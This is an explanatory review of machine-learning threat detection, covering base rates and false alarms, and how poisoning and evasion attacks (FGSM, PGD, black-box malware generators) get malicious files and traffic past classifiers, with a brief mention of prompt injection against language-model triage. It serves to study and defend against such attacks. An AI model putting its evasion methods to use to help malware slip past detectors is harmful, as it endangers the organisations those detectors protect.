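# How manipulated inputs and poor data undermine AI threat prediction

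## How AI threat prediction works and when it fails

AI threat prediction uses machine learning to estimate how dangerous something on a computer network is, such as a file, an email, a connection between two machines or a newly published software flaw. A model scores each one, and the system raises an alert or blocks it when the score passes a set level. Organisations rely on these systems mainly because there are too many events for staff to read. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites practitioner reports that the monitoring platforms of large companies take in tens to hundreds of billions of events a day.

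The older method, signature detection, uses software to search for activity that matches written descriptions of known attacks, so it misses any attack nobody has described. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), contrasts it with anomaly detection, which treats anything unusual for a given user or machine as suspect. Many current systems are classifiers, trained on examples of harmless and malicious activity. According to *Machine Learning (In) Security* (Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues, 2024), classifiers do reasonably well on known attacks and their close variants but hardly ever catch a wholly new one, while anomaly detectors do better on new attacks but give analysts little idea why they flagged something.

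A threat classifier is a model that scores an input for maliciousness and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Malware classifiers score files. Network intrusion detection systems monitor traffic for signs of attack, using signatures, learned models or both. Phishing filters score emails and web pages for attempts to trick people into giving up passwords or money. Exploit forecasts cover a longer timescale. They estimate which known software vulnerabilities attackers will use, so that an organisation with thousands of unpatched flaws can first fix those most likely to be exploited. Language models are mostly used after other tools have raised alerts, to sort the alerts by urgency (triage) and summarise the evidence for an analyst.

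### Following one file

One example of AI threat prediction is judging whether a Windows program just uploaded to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products, is malicious. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of 3.2 million files submitted to VirusTotal and a simple classifier trained on it, so readers can examine every step.

The raw data are the program's bytes. Without running the program, software converts them into features, the numbers that the model will receive. EMBER2024 has 2,568 features for each file. They record the file's size, how random its bytes look, which of 76 informative strings or patterns it contains, the layout information in its header, the type of certificate (if any) that verifies its publisher, and any errors that occurred during extraction. Researchers call the space of these numbers feature space,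 and they call the real files and traffic problem space. The distinction matters because the model scores only the features, which an attacker can't change except by changing the file.

The model is a LightGBM classifier, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Joyce and colleagues trained it for 500 rounds on 2.6 million files from 52 weeks of submissions. It gives each file a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a file is flagged as malicious. Lowering the threshold catches more malware but also interrupts more harmless programs. In tests on files from the 12 weeks after the training period, the classifier caught 94.48% of malicious files at the threshold where it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones.

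If our program scores above the threshold, the system raises an alert. The response varies by organisation, but Edris (2025) describes the usual sequence in *Utilisation of Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Capabilities*. The security team investigates the alert, checks it against other events and, if the threat is real, isolates the affected machine to stop the attack from spreading. What the team learns is then used to retrain the model.

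Retraining requires a label marking each program as malicious or harmless, and a reliable label takes time. EMBER2024 looked up each file again at least 90 days after submission, and required every file suspected of being harmless to have a fresh scan at least 30 days after it first appeared. It labeled a file harmless if no antivirus product had flagged it by then, and malicious if five or more unrelated products had. It discarded everything in between, which a system in live use cannot do. The wait mattered because 6,315 of the malicious files had passed every product on VirusTotal when they first appeared, so a model trained on first-day labels would have learned to treat them as safe.

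### Following one network connection

Network traffic goes through similar stages. Ceschin and colleagues distinguish the captured packets, a summary of them (who connected to whom, with which protocol), and the features computed from that summary, such as counts of packets and bytes.

*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, gives an unusually detailed record of the later stages. It covers four years of alerts at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, where a nine-person security operations centre (the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks) monitors thousands of servers. The team uses Zeek, an open-source monitoring tool, with hand-written rules where another organisation might use a learned model. In November 2021 an attacker who had been trying several of the organisation's machines found a server with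 a misconfigured database, connected to it at 03:42 and was downloading files onto it two minutes later. The server then began to scan other networks and guess passwords, which triggered many alerts, 1,069 of them for web login attempts. Nearly all of the alerts concerned what the server did after the break-in. Analysts cut the server off, confirmed that a download was malicious and later examined a copy of the system.

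Since 2020, the centre has used a router to block addresses tied to certain kinds of alerts automatically, without an analyst. But the label for a serious incident still comes from a person writing a forensic report, and the investigation after an attack took 53 days on average. Such labels are also very scarce. Over four years, Zeek produced 115 million alerts, while the centre confirmed 11 successful attacks, four of which the network alerts could not have revealed.

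### Counting right and wrong alerts

A detector's *detection rate*, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of malicious inputs that it flags. Its *false positive rate* is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. *Precision* is the share of alerts that concern real threats. The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate; it runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either of them is low. The *base rate* is the share of all inputs that are malicious, which depends on the network being monitored and not on the detector.

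Suppose a network produces 1,000,000 events a day, of which 100 are attacks, and a detector flags 99% of the attacks and 1% of the harmless events.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless events | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

The analysts receive 10,098 alerts, of which 99 are real. Precision is therefore just under 1%, and the F1 score is about 0.02. Most people's first guess at the precision is much higher. It is this low because harmless events outnumber attacks by almost 10,000 to one, so the 1% of harmless events that trigger alerts far outnumber the 99% of attacks that do.

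In intrusion detection, Axelsson called the mistake of overlooking this the base-rate fallacy. He first gives a medical example. If a test is 99% accurate and one person in 10,000 is ill, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of having the disease. He then applies Bayes' theorem to a small computer installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which touches ten records. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false positive rate as low as one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alerts to be real. At one in 1,000, only about 2% are real. The detection rate matters much less. Lowering it from 100% to 70% at the stricter false positive rate reduces the share of alerts that are real only from 66% to 58%.

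In the million-event example, too, catching the hundredth attack would leave precision at about 1%. For half the alerts to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall about a hundredfold, to roughly one in 10,000.

A benchmark score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what share of the test inputs is malicious. Half of the files in the EMBER2024 test set are malicious, and at a 1% false positive rate, about 99% of the classifier's alerts are correct. If the same classifier, with the same error rates, scanned a stream where one file in 10,000 was malicious, about one alert in 107 would be correct. Joyce and colleagues note that many malware detection tasks need a false positive rate below 0.1%.

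Some popular measures don't reveal this problem. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 99% for the detector in the table but 99.99% for a detector that never raises an alert. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, make a similar point about the ROC curve, which plots detection rate against false positive rate as the threshold moves. Neither rate depends on the base rate, so with one attack per 100 harmless events, the curve can look excellent at a point where the detector raises 100 false alerts for every 99 true ones. They reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that more than half used unsuitable performance measures, at least partly. Accuracy figures also don't settle which method is best. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, found individually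 careful studies that rank intrusion detection algorithms in contradictory orders, and attributed this to differences in how the studies tested them.

### Useless detectors and unusable ones

Bayes' theorem also gives an exact sense to the word "useless". Write *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false positive rate. Then

precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

If *d* equals *f*, both cancel and precision equals *b*. An alert then carries no information: the flagged event is exactly as likely to be an attack as one picked blindly from the stream. A detector that flags events by coin toss has a detection rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 50%, and in the million-event example it would raise 50 true alerts and 499,950 false ones. So would any other detector with those two rates, however elaborate. Flagging everything gives a detection rate of 100% and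 is just as useless, which is why a detection rate quoted without its false positive rate means nothing. (If *d* is lower than *f*, an alert is actually weak evidence that the event is harmless.)

An alert multiplies the odds that an event is an attack by *d*/*f*. For the detector in the table, that factor is 99, which raises the odds from 1:9,999 to 1:101. The detector is very good by this standard, since a flagged event is about a hundred times more likely to be an attack than an average event. But it may still be unusable, because checking a day's alerts at ten minutes each would fill about 210 eight-hour shifts.

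False alarms can make a classifier fail in use even if its detection rate stays the same. Axelsson assumed that operators would tolerate at most 50% false alarms, and thought even that was generous. He based this judgment on research on control rooms in power stations and paper mills, since there were no experiments on security staff. He also repeats an old piece of security lore that the best time to try to get around a burglar alarm is during normal working hours, because guards who are used to false alarms are more likely to be lax if it goes off.

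Published detectors have this problem too. *Hybrid CNN-LSTM Framework for Intelligent Cyber Attack Detection and Prevention* (2026) presents a neural network that catches about 98.8% of attacks and has a false positive rate of 2%, down from 5.5% for an older method. On a network with 50,000 connections an hour, that is still about 1,000 false alerts an hour. When experiments in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) made a simulated organisation ten times larger, false positives from signature rules rose from 4,600 to 65,000 a day. Computing cost stayed under $0.0003 per million events. Methods that combine several signals before alerting produced a steady number of alerts, but for one of them the detection rate within a fixed number of alerts fell from 0.62 to 0.32, because each attack had to be picked out from ten times as much background activity.

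Real alerts are messier than the table suggests. At the Illinois centre, Yang and colleagues counted between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which only 0.01% related to successful attacks. Another 27% came from failed attacks, and 49% were benign triggers, meaning alerts that correctly matched a rule but had an innocent explanation, such as an outdated program that the organisation keeps on purpose. Precision is therefore 0.01% or about 27%, depending on whether a failed attack counts as a real threat. These figures describe a single centre with an unusually open network, so the exact shares will not apply to a bank. But the practitioners whom Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic interviewed for *99% False Positives* also attributed most of their false alarms to benign triggers.

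According to Ndichu and colleagues, staff respond to such a load by writing blanket suppression rules, skimming alerts by severity, and relying on whatever severity score the tool assigns. They warn that each practice creates blind spots for a skilled attacker. One common remedy is an exclusion, which stops a rule from firing on activity somebody has judged innocent. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) finds that exclusions accumulate and persist in rule collections. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the long-standing dilemma that acting on every signal costs too much, while ignoring the signals defeats the purpose of having a detector.

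A second stage of screening can help a great deal, because real attacks make up a larger share of the events it receives. In the million-event example, one alert in 102 is real. A second detector with the same error rates would leave about 98 true alerts and 100 false ones, so nearly half would be real. This assumes that the second detector errs independently of the first, which is optimistic if both use the same features. The second stage also cannot recover the attack that the first stage missed.

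*GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) describes a language-model agent that works after triage. It takes incidents that other Copilot systems have marked as high priority, searches the surrounding logs for activity that the original alerts missed, and raises a new alert when it finds some. Over 120 days, customers graded 1,088 of its alerts and judged 80.1% of them correct. That is a far higher share than in any of the raw alert streams described here, probably in part because the agent examines only high-priority incidents. Such help is needed because, by Microsoft's internal measurements, an organisation can face up to 232 incidents a day, and 51% of them are never resolved.

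### Where attacks and errors enter

The detection and false positive rates measured in testing may not hold in use, although everything so far assumes they do. Failures differ in whether someone caused them on purpose and where in the process they entered.

*Evasion* means changing a malicious input so that an already trained classifier passes it as harmless, without altering the model itself. *Poisoning* means corrupting the data from which a system learns, so that it later makes the errors the attacker wants. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards institute's catalogue of such attacks, places poisoning in the training stage and evasion in the deployment stage. The distinction goes back to early research on spam filters and other learning systems, according to a survey also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues,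 2026). Evasion requires control only over the attacker's own file or traffic, while poisoning requires some way into the training data but may affect how the system classifies inputs the attacker never touched. Axelsson had already noted the danger of poisoning for anomaly detection, where an attacker might gradually train the system to treat illegitimate activity as ordinary.

Accidental errors can do the same damage at the same points. Both the catalogue and the survey exclude them as a separate subject. This makes sense for measurement, because testing a detector on a fair sample of past data can estimate how often it errs by chance but not how often it will err against someone searching for its mistakes.

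| Step | Deliberate corruption | Accidental error |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting training data | Poisoning: an attacker plants or alters examples | The sample leaves out or exaggerates some kinds of activity |
| Labelling | Poisoning: an attacker gets false labels accepted | Label noise, such as malware marked harmless |
| Computing features | Evasion: content hidden where the software misreads the file | The software cannot parse an odd but harmless file |
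| Scoring new inputs | Evasion, including prompt injection: planted text that a language model treats as an instruction | Concept drift: threats or normal activity have changed since training |
| Setting the threshold | Poisoning of the data used to set it | Staff tune it on traffic unlike their own |
| Alert and response | An attacker acts amid alarms that staff have stopped reading | Staff dismiss or suppress a real alert |

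An attacker can also make a model less useful without causing it to miss threats. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish integrity attacks, which make a model give the wrong answers the attacker wants, from availability attacks, which stop people from getting dependable service from it. In the million-event example, poisoning that raised the false positive rate from 1% to 5% would leave all 99 detections in place, but analysts would have to find them among about 50,000 false alerts.

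A failure at one step can also cause a failure at another, because the model is retrained on later labels. Suppose an attacker disguises a malicious file so well that every antivirus product still misses it when it is re-scanned a month later. Under the EMBER2024 rule, that file counts as harmless, and the next version of the model is trained on it as safe software.

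## How attackers alter inputs to avoid detection

To evade detection, an attacker starts with a malicious file or connection, *x*, that a detector flags, and searches for an altered version, *x′*, that does the same harm but scores below the alert threshold. That is, *s*(*x′*) < *t*, where *s* is the detector's score and *t* is the threshold.

Specifying which altered versions of a malicious program still work is hard, so many experiments instead let each feature move by at most ε (epsilon) from its original value. This limit comes from research on image recognition, where the aim was to fool a model with a change too small for a person to notice. Malware authors don't need to keep their changes that small, so ε is only a rough approximation of what they can do. It can rule out changes they could make, such as doubling a file's size when the program would still run. It can also allow changes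 they may be unable to make, such as a tiny change to a feature that records something the victim's machine does.

### A worked example

Suppose a detector multiplies three features by the weights 2, −1 and 0.5, adds the results, and raises an alert if the total is above 2.5. A malicious input with features (1, 0, 2) scores 2 + 0 + 1 = 3, so the detector catches it.

An attacker who can move every feature by up to 0.2 does best by lowering the two features with positive weights and raising the one with a negative weight. The input becomes (0.8, 0.2, 1.8), which scores 1.6 − 0.2 + 0.9 = 2.3, so the detector misses the attack. But if the attacker can't change the first feature, perhaps because it describes how the victim's server replies, the best available input is (1, 0.2, 1.8). It scores 2.7, and the detector still catches it. To evade detection, the attacker would have to move each of the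 other two features by more than 1/3, compared with just over 1/7 when all three can change.

For a detector of this kind, the score falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights of the features the attacker can change. Small changes therefore add up when there are many features. With 1,000 such features that each have a weight of 0.1, moving every one by 0.01 lowers the score by 1. A detector is also harder to evade if most of its weight is on features the attacker can't change.

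### Following the gradient

A neural network has no single weight for each feature, because the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others. Calculus supplies a local equivalent. Training software measures how wrong a model's answer is with a number called the loss, and it can calculate how fast the loss would rise or fall if each input feature increased slightly. The list of those rates is the gradient. The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) uses only their signs:

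*x′* = *x* + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at *x*)

In the worked example, lowering a malicious input's score increases the detector's error, so the signs are (−1, +1, −1) and the formula gives (0.8, 0.2, 1.8), as before.

One step is the best possible attack on that detector, since its weights are the same everywhere. In a neural network the gradient changes as the input moves, and a direction that looked good at the start may stop helping halfway. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) deals with this by repeating a smaller step of size α:

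*x*ₖ₊₁ = clip(*x*ₖ + α · sign(gradient of the loss at *x*ₖ))

Here "clip" means pulling back any feature that has strayed more than ε from its original value.

Attacks that calculate a gradient directly are white-box attacks because they require the model's internals. Some of the most widely used detectors have no useful gradient, even for an attacker with a full copy. A decision tree scores an input using a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a connection lasted longer than two seconds. A slight change to the input usually has no effect, but the score jumps if the change flips the result of a test. The same is true of a random forest, which combines the votes of many trees, and of the LightGBM models used to detect malware.

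### Searching without the gradient

A black-box attack doesn't require access to the detector's internals. If the detector returns its score, the attacker can alter one feature at a time and keep the changes that lower the score. If it returns only a verdict, the search is harder, because the attacker can't tell whether a change helped until the verdict flips. Even so, *MiniMal* (Li, 2025) reports a verdict-only attack that succeeded more than 98% of the time against three machine-learning malware detectors. The altered files still worked when run in a sandbox, an isolated machine for watching what a program does.

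Querying a real security product takes time and, as Kozák, Jureček and colleagues (2023) point out in *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware*, could reveal the attacker. In a transfer attack, the attacker instead trains their own model, called a surrogate, finds inputs that fool it, and hopes the same inputs fool the real detector.

It is hard to predict how well altered inputs will fool a detector. Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, attacked a random forest that classified Windows files from 30 features. They trained a small neural network, called a surrogate, to imitate the forest's classifications, altered inputs to fool the surrogate, and gave them to the forest. The forest misclassified at most 52.9% of inputs under the single-step attack and 45.2% under the iterated attack, compared with about 12% of unaltered files. The iterated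 attack's lower rate is surprising, since iteration is supposed to make an attack stronger. Alevcan and colleagues think the iterated attack fits the quirks of the surrogate too closely. Their figures don't really support this, because they imply that both attacks fooled the surrogate about 66% of the time. A simpler explanation is that the iterated attack's changes were about 21% smaller overall.

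### A random forest that collapsed and one that didn't

Random forests look either very fragile or very sturdy, depending on the experiment. The most dramatic failure comes from Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. They used 1.23 million flows (summaries of network connections) from a dataset of traffic among smart devices, each labeled as harmless or as one of 11 types of attack. They trained three models on 80% of the flows and altered the rest with FGSM and PGD. The models were a random forest, an LSTM (a neural network designed for sequences), and what they call a convolutional neural network (CNN), although the network they describe has fully connected layers and no convolutions.

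They first rescaled each feature by its standard deviation, so ε = 0.01 means a change of one hundredth of a standard deviation. The table gives each model's percentage accuracy.

| Model | Unaltered | FGSM, ε = 0.01 | PGD, ε = 0.01 | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "CNN" | 99.1 | 95.5 | 85.4 | 49.5 | 28.7 |
| LSTM | 99.4 | 85.0 | 68.6 | 51.3 | 29.6 |
| Random forest | 99.98 | 26.8 | 26.9 | 26.6 | 28.0 |

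The forest model was the most accurate of the three on ordinary data, but it did far worse than the others under the smallest change to the inputs. Raj and colleagues attribute this to the forest's yes-or-no thresholds, which a tiny change can cross, and recommend CNNs for intrusion detection where attackers may try to evade it. At the largest changes, though, the attack that altered inputs in repeated steps left all three models performing about equally badly.

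The damage also varied by type of attack. The F1 score for reconnaissance, in which an attacker scans a network for machines and weaknesses, fell by up to 78%, while the score for password guessing fell by as little as 0.04% under similar changes. For the two neural networks, harmless traffic fared worst, with an F1 score of around 0.2 under FGSM at ε = 0.1. Raj and colleagues link the weakness on reconnaissance to low values of a robustness measure called CLEVER. But they calculate it as the average distance between flows of the same type, which doesn't involve the model. The low values show that scans resemble one another, but don't directly measure how close scans are to being mistaken for other traffic.

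At ε = 0.01, the forest probably labelled almost every flow harmless, which would put its detection rate close to zero. It had an accuracy of 26.8% and a weighted F1 score of 0.116. Harmless flows make up 26.9% of the test set, so a model that labelled every flow harmless would have nearly the same results, with an accuracy of 26.9% and a weighted F1 score of 0.114.

It is unclear whether a real attacker could do this, because Raj and colleagues changed the numbers given to the models and never built the corresponding traffic. They describe the changes in their methods section as ones an attacker could plausibly make, but concede in their limitations that all of the altered flows would amount to broken packets. Traffic features also constrain one another. For instance, a connection's bytes per second follow from its size and duration, so an attacker can't set all three freely. Ennaji, De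 Gaspari and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, give this difficulty as a reason why researchers often leave such attacks out.

The feature list raises a more specific doubt because it includes each flow's ID and timestamp. People who record attack datasets often run one type of attack at a time, so a model can get nearly everything right by learning when each attack took place. If the timestamps had a standard deviation of one day, ε = 0.01 would move a flow by about 14 minutes, which could put it in the wrong part of the recording. An attacker can choose when to strike, but that doesn't disguise the traffic. Raj and colleagues converted the flow ID to an arbitrary whole number, so changing it slightly turns it into the ID of some other connection, or of none. Reliance on these two features would explain both the near-perfect accuracy and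 its sudden collapse, but settling the question would require retraining the forest without them.

The three models also faced different attacks. Raj and colleagues calculated the changes for each neural network from its own gradient. The forest has no gradient, so they reused the changes made to fool the CNN. Attacks usually weaken when transferred to another model, but these changes lowered the CNN's accuracy by under 4 percentage points and the forest's by 73. The forest seems to fail under any change to its inputs, rather than being fooled by a well-designed attack. Random noise of the same size would test this. Raj and colleagues ran a noise test and concluded that the CNN coped best, but they give no figures for the forest. They also altered the harmless flows in the test set, which an attacker doesn't control, and this accounts for some of the neural networks' lost accuracy.

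*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) avoids most of these problems and reports the opposite ranking. Zaro used a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a popular collection of recorded network traffic, and removed the addresses, ports, flow IDs and timestamps. The attacks could change only 42 of the remaining 82 features, the ones that depend on what an attacker's own machine sends and when. After each change, software rounded counts to whole numbers and made sure each mean lay between the corresponding minimum and maximum. Zaro set every detector to flag about 1% of harmless traffic.

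The limits let an attacker roughly double a typical feature at ε = 0.2 and multiply it by five at ε = 0.5. Zaro also attacked the forest directly with two searches. The first queried the forest's score, and the second looked for the exact thresholds in its trees. At ε = 0.5 the forest still caught 99.8% of attacks from the first search and 99.3% from the second. A convolutional network's detection rate fell to 90.9% in the worst case with ε no higher than 0.2. A search that changes one feature at a time might miss evasions that need several features to change together, so Zaro also used optimisation to solve the search exactly, which confirmed the scores of the forest and another tree-based model.

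Zaro's test used different traffic from Raj and colleagues', and its models only had to separate attacks from harmless traffic, so mistaking one type of scan for another didn't count as an error. These differences mean it isn't a replication. But Zaro's forest also has yes-or-no thresholds, and its performance didn't collapse. Thresholds alone therefore can't explain the collapse, and the recommendation to avoid forests looks premature.

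Zaro's main finding is that a detector can resist nearly every alteration of the attacks it was trained on and still miss much of the traffic from a new family of attacks. When Zaro left a whole family out of training and then tested the detectors on it, the forest caught an average of 76.2% of the traffic and the convolutional network 25.8%.

### Malware built to pass EMBER

The EMBER classifier, released in 2018 with a dataset of about 1.1 million Windows files, is a standard target in research on malware evasion. It works much like its successor, EMBER2024, and uses a LightGBM model with 2,381 features, including how often each byte value occurs and which outside functions the file calls. Each file gets a score from 0 to 1. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) count a file as malicious if it scores above 0.871, a threshold meant to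 keep the false positive rate under 0.1%.

EMBER is convenient to attack because it is free and easy to query, but it is no longer a strong detector. Košťál and Jureček found that it caught only 42.1% of the unaltered files in one collection of real malware, while EMBER2024 caught 97.6%.

The other common target is MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes. An attacker with a copy can use its gradient to work out which bytes most affect the verdict, and sometimes those bytes should be irrelevant. Kozák and colleagues describe earlier work that evaded MalConv more than 86% of the time by altering only a header that Windows files keep for compatibility with MS-DOS. Demetrio, Coull and colleagues (2021) likewise note in *Adversarial EXEmples* that changing relatively few bytes can be enough to bypass detectors that don't run the file.

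That shortcut doesn't work on EMBER's trees, so attackers use generators, programs that alter a malicious file, submit it to the classifier and try again. Kozák and colleagues built one called AMG, which can make ten kinds of alteration, such as adding harmless content that never runs or renaming a section of the file. They chose alterations meant to leave the program's behaviour unchanged, and tested each on 100 harmless programs (most left at least 98 working, but one left only 66). AMG receives EMBER's verdict on each file but not its score. It chooses alterations by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which software is rewarded for success and gradually repeats the actions that led to it more often.

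AMG got 53.84% of malicious files past EMBER in a test on 2,000 files it hadn't trained on, excluding any that EMBER already missed. Kozák and colleagues had chosen this version because it reached 90.38% on a separate set of files, so some of that earlier success was specific to those files. Picking alterations at random, with up to 50 tries per file, got 36.88% past EMBER, so training helped, but more than a third of the files could evade detection without a learned strategy.

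Kozák and colleagues then submitted the altered files to MalConv and to eight leading antivirus products on VirusTotal. They did the same with files from MAB-Malware, an older generator that they had also used against EMBER. The table shows the percentage of files that evaded detection.

| Generator, aimed at EMBER | EMBER | MalConv | Eight antivirus products, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMG, trained | 53.84 | 11.41 | 2.31 |
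| AMG, random choices | 36.88 | 7.65 | 11.65 |
| MAB-Malware | 76.12 | 60.1 | 2.61 |

Both trained generators lost nearly all of their success against the commercial products. MAB-Malware had a high success rate when transferred to MalConv, another research model, but that result did not help predict how well it would transfer to antivirus software.

Surprisingly, random choices did best against the products, with evasion rates from 2.15% to 34.48% depending on the product. *Combining Generators of Adversarial Malware Examples to Increase Evasion Rate* (2023) reports the same ranking of five generators, but its highest and lowest rates also match to two decimal places, so it probably uses the same data and shouldn't count as a second confirmation. Košťál and Jureček do cite an independent precedent from an early generator, Gym-malware. It cut the median number of VirusTotal products flagging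 a file from 54 of 65 to 26 with its trained strategy, and to 16 with random choices. A plausible reason is that training teaches a generator the weaknesses of one model, and targeting those doesn't help against a product that doesn't share them.

Generators evade a product much more often when they can test samples against it directly. *MAB-Malware* (2020) includes tests against three commercial antivirus engines, and Košťál and Jureček give its success rate against commercial products as 32% to 48%. That is more than ten times the same generator's 2.61% success rate by transfer from EMBER. The products and years differ, so the ratio isn't exact, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

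*MalwareTotal*, by He, Fu and colleagues, reports the highest rates. Its generator combines more kinds of alteration and chooses them in sequence. It evaded MalConv every time, EMBER 98.67% of the time, Avast 92.63%, ESET 98.52% and the open-source scanner ClamAV 95.33%. The paper counts how many times the generator has to query its target, which suggests that it attacked each product directly. If so, these figures don't contradict the 2.31% for AMG, because they measure what an attacker can do with unlimited practice against a particular product, while AMG's measures what happens when the attacker has practised on something else. MalwareTotal also seems to be a better generator. Košťál and Jureček cite its comparison with a rival, GAMMA, which evaded Avast and ESET only 17.33% and 14.93% of the time.

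Neither number measures an attacker's chance of getting into an organisation. Košťál and Jureček warn that the antivirus products on VirusTotal may have different settings from the versions that customers run, and may lack the cloud service that runs suspicious files to see what they do. A file that escapes one product may also be caught by another. In a test on 200 files, GAMMA lowered the average number of VirusTotal products that flagged a file from about 47 to about 35. This would help an attacker only if the victim relied on one of the dozen or so products that it fooled.

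Newer detectors are also harder to evade. Košťál and Jureček used five generators to produce a large collection of altered malware. Of the files that the 2018 EMBER model had originally detected, 98.4% of one group and 92.2% of another evaded it after being altered. When they aimed generators at EMBER2024, few attempts succeeded. They conclude that current generators can't evade more advanced classifiers within reasonable limits of time and file size. High evasion rates against the 2018 model are therefore weak evidence about detectors in use today, although a determined attacker might do better than these tools, which were mostly research software running with default settings.

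### Real files that every scanner missed

Researchers made all of these altered files, but EMBER2024 also includes 6,315 malicious files from the real world that every antivirus product on VirusTotal at first missed. Joyce and colleagues kept these files out of the ordinary training and test data to serve as a separate "challenge" set. Their classifier also did poorly on them. Its area under the precision-recall curve, which in effect averages precision over all detection rates, was 0.9971 on the ordinary test set and 0.5722 on the challenge set.

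Part of that fall comes from the smaller share of malware in the challenge test, which mixes the 6,315 files with 303,000 harmless ones. But Joyce and colleagues ran another test with an even smaller share of malware, using 2,709 files from families that were missing from the training data, and the classifier scored 0.8992. This suggests that the challenge files are harder to recognise than even malware from unfamiliar families. The chance that a malicious file scores below a randomly chosen harmless one, which doesn't depend on the share of malware, also rose from 0.3% to 4.6%.

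Nobody used the classifier to choose these files or needed to target it, yet whatever got them past about 70 commercial scanners also made them difficult for this separately trained model to classify. This is a kind of transfer, which seems at odds with the generators' poor transfer. The direction of transfer may explain the difference. A file that escapes many different products probably lacks the usual signs of malware altogether, whereas a file altered until it just passes EMBER may keep most of them.

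The dataset doesn't show why antivirus software missed these files. Some attackers may have tested version after version against the software until one got through, which would be deliberate evasion. Others may simply have written new malware. The count of 6,315 also can't be used to estimate how often malware is missed, because Joyce and colleagues gathered as many such files as they could find but took only a fixed weekly quota of ordinary malware.

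## What limits evasion of detectors in use

Most of the attacks described so far assume that the attacker knows something about the detector or can at least see its verdicts, and many assume that the attacker can directly set the features the detector uses. These assumptions often fail in use. A network intrusion detection system runs inside an organisation, where outsiders can't see it. Antivirus software is much more exposed, because anyone can buy a copy and test attacks on it.

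### Why network detectors are hard to attack

elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, make the sceptics' case most fully. They reviewed attacks published since 2022 and drew an attack tree, a diagram that breaks down an attacker's goal into everything needed to achieve it. Many of its branches end in something an outsider is unlikely to have.

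Outsiders mostly lack the information they need to evade a detector. An attacker needs the model to calculate a gradient, and needs the model's verdicts to search without one, but a network detector sends its alerts to the security team, not to the attacker. If nothing happens after an attack, the attacker cannot tell whether the detector missed it or an analyst has not read the alert yet. Even a transfer attack requires a good idea of which features the detector uses, and elShehaby and Matrawy complain that many supposedly black-box experiments give the attacker this knowledge. An attacker who had broken into the detector could query it freely, and could then use trial and error instead of gradients. Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, add that security planners normally treat an attacker with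 that much access as having already beaten the network's defences.

The features also limit what an attacker can change. Many depend on each other or on the victim's replies. Others are yes-or-no flags or, like the protocol number, can take only certain values.

Finally, the altered traffic still has to work. If a packet's header gives the wrong length, the receiving machine discards the packet. If the attacker changes the content, the malicious command inside may no longer do anything. Researchers seldom check whether altered traffic still works, according to a 2023 survey by He, Kim and Asghar that elShehaby and Matrawy cite.

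elShehaby and Matrawy did find three published attacks that avoid most of these problems, but each has a catch. Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi (2024) padded packets with random bytes, which requires no knowledge of the detector. The effect is inconsistent, and padding can even make an attack easier to detect. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025) inferred the detector's reactions from signs such as response times and processor load. Those signs vary with how busy the network is, and an outsider would normally have no way to read the processor load at all. Debicha and colleagues (2023) trained a surrogate on traffic captured by infected machines, but assumed that the attacker had half of the real detector's training data. elShehaby and Matrawy consider the random padding the most practical of the three, and they don't claim that network detectors are safe.

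### Turning features back into a working program

Malware authors face a version of the same problem. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, gave it a general form. Let *z* be a real program and φ the procedure that computes its features, so that *x* = φ(*z*). An attack in feature space finds a change δ such that the detector passes *x* + δ. The attacker then needs a program with those features, and there is usually no way to run φ backwards. If the attacker makes a change *T* to the program, the new features are

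φ(*T*(*z*)) = *x* + δ + η

where η stands for side-effect features, the extra changes needed to keep the program working. They can push the score either way, and the attacker often can't predict them.

The detector in the earlier worked example had weights of 2, −1 and 0.5, gave a malicious input a score of 3, and raised an alert above 2.5. Suppose the attacker adds harmless-looking code that raises the second feature by 1. That change alone would lower the score to 2, which is too low to raise an alert. But if the code needs a supporting library that raises the third feature by 1.2, the score only falls to 2.6, and the detector still raises an alert.

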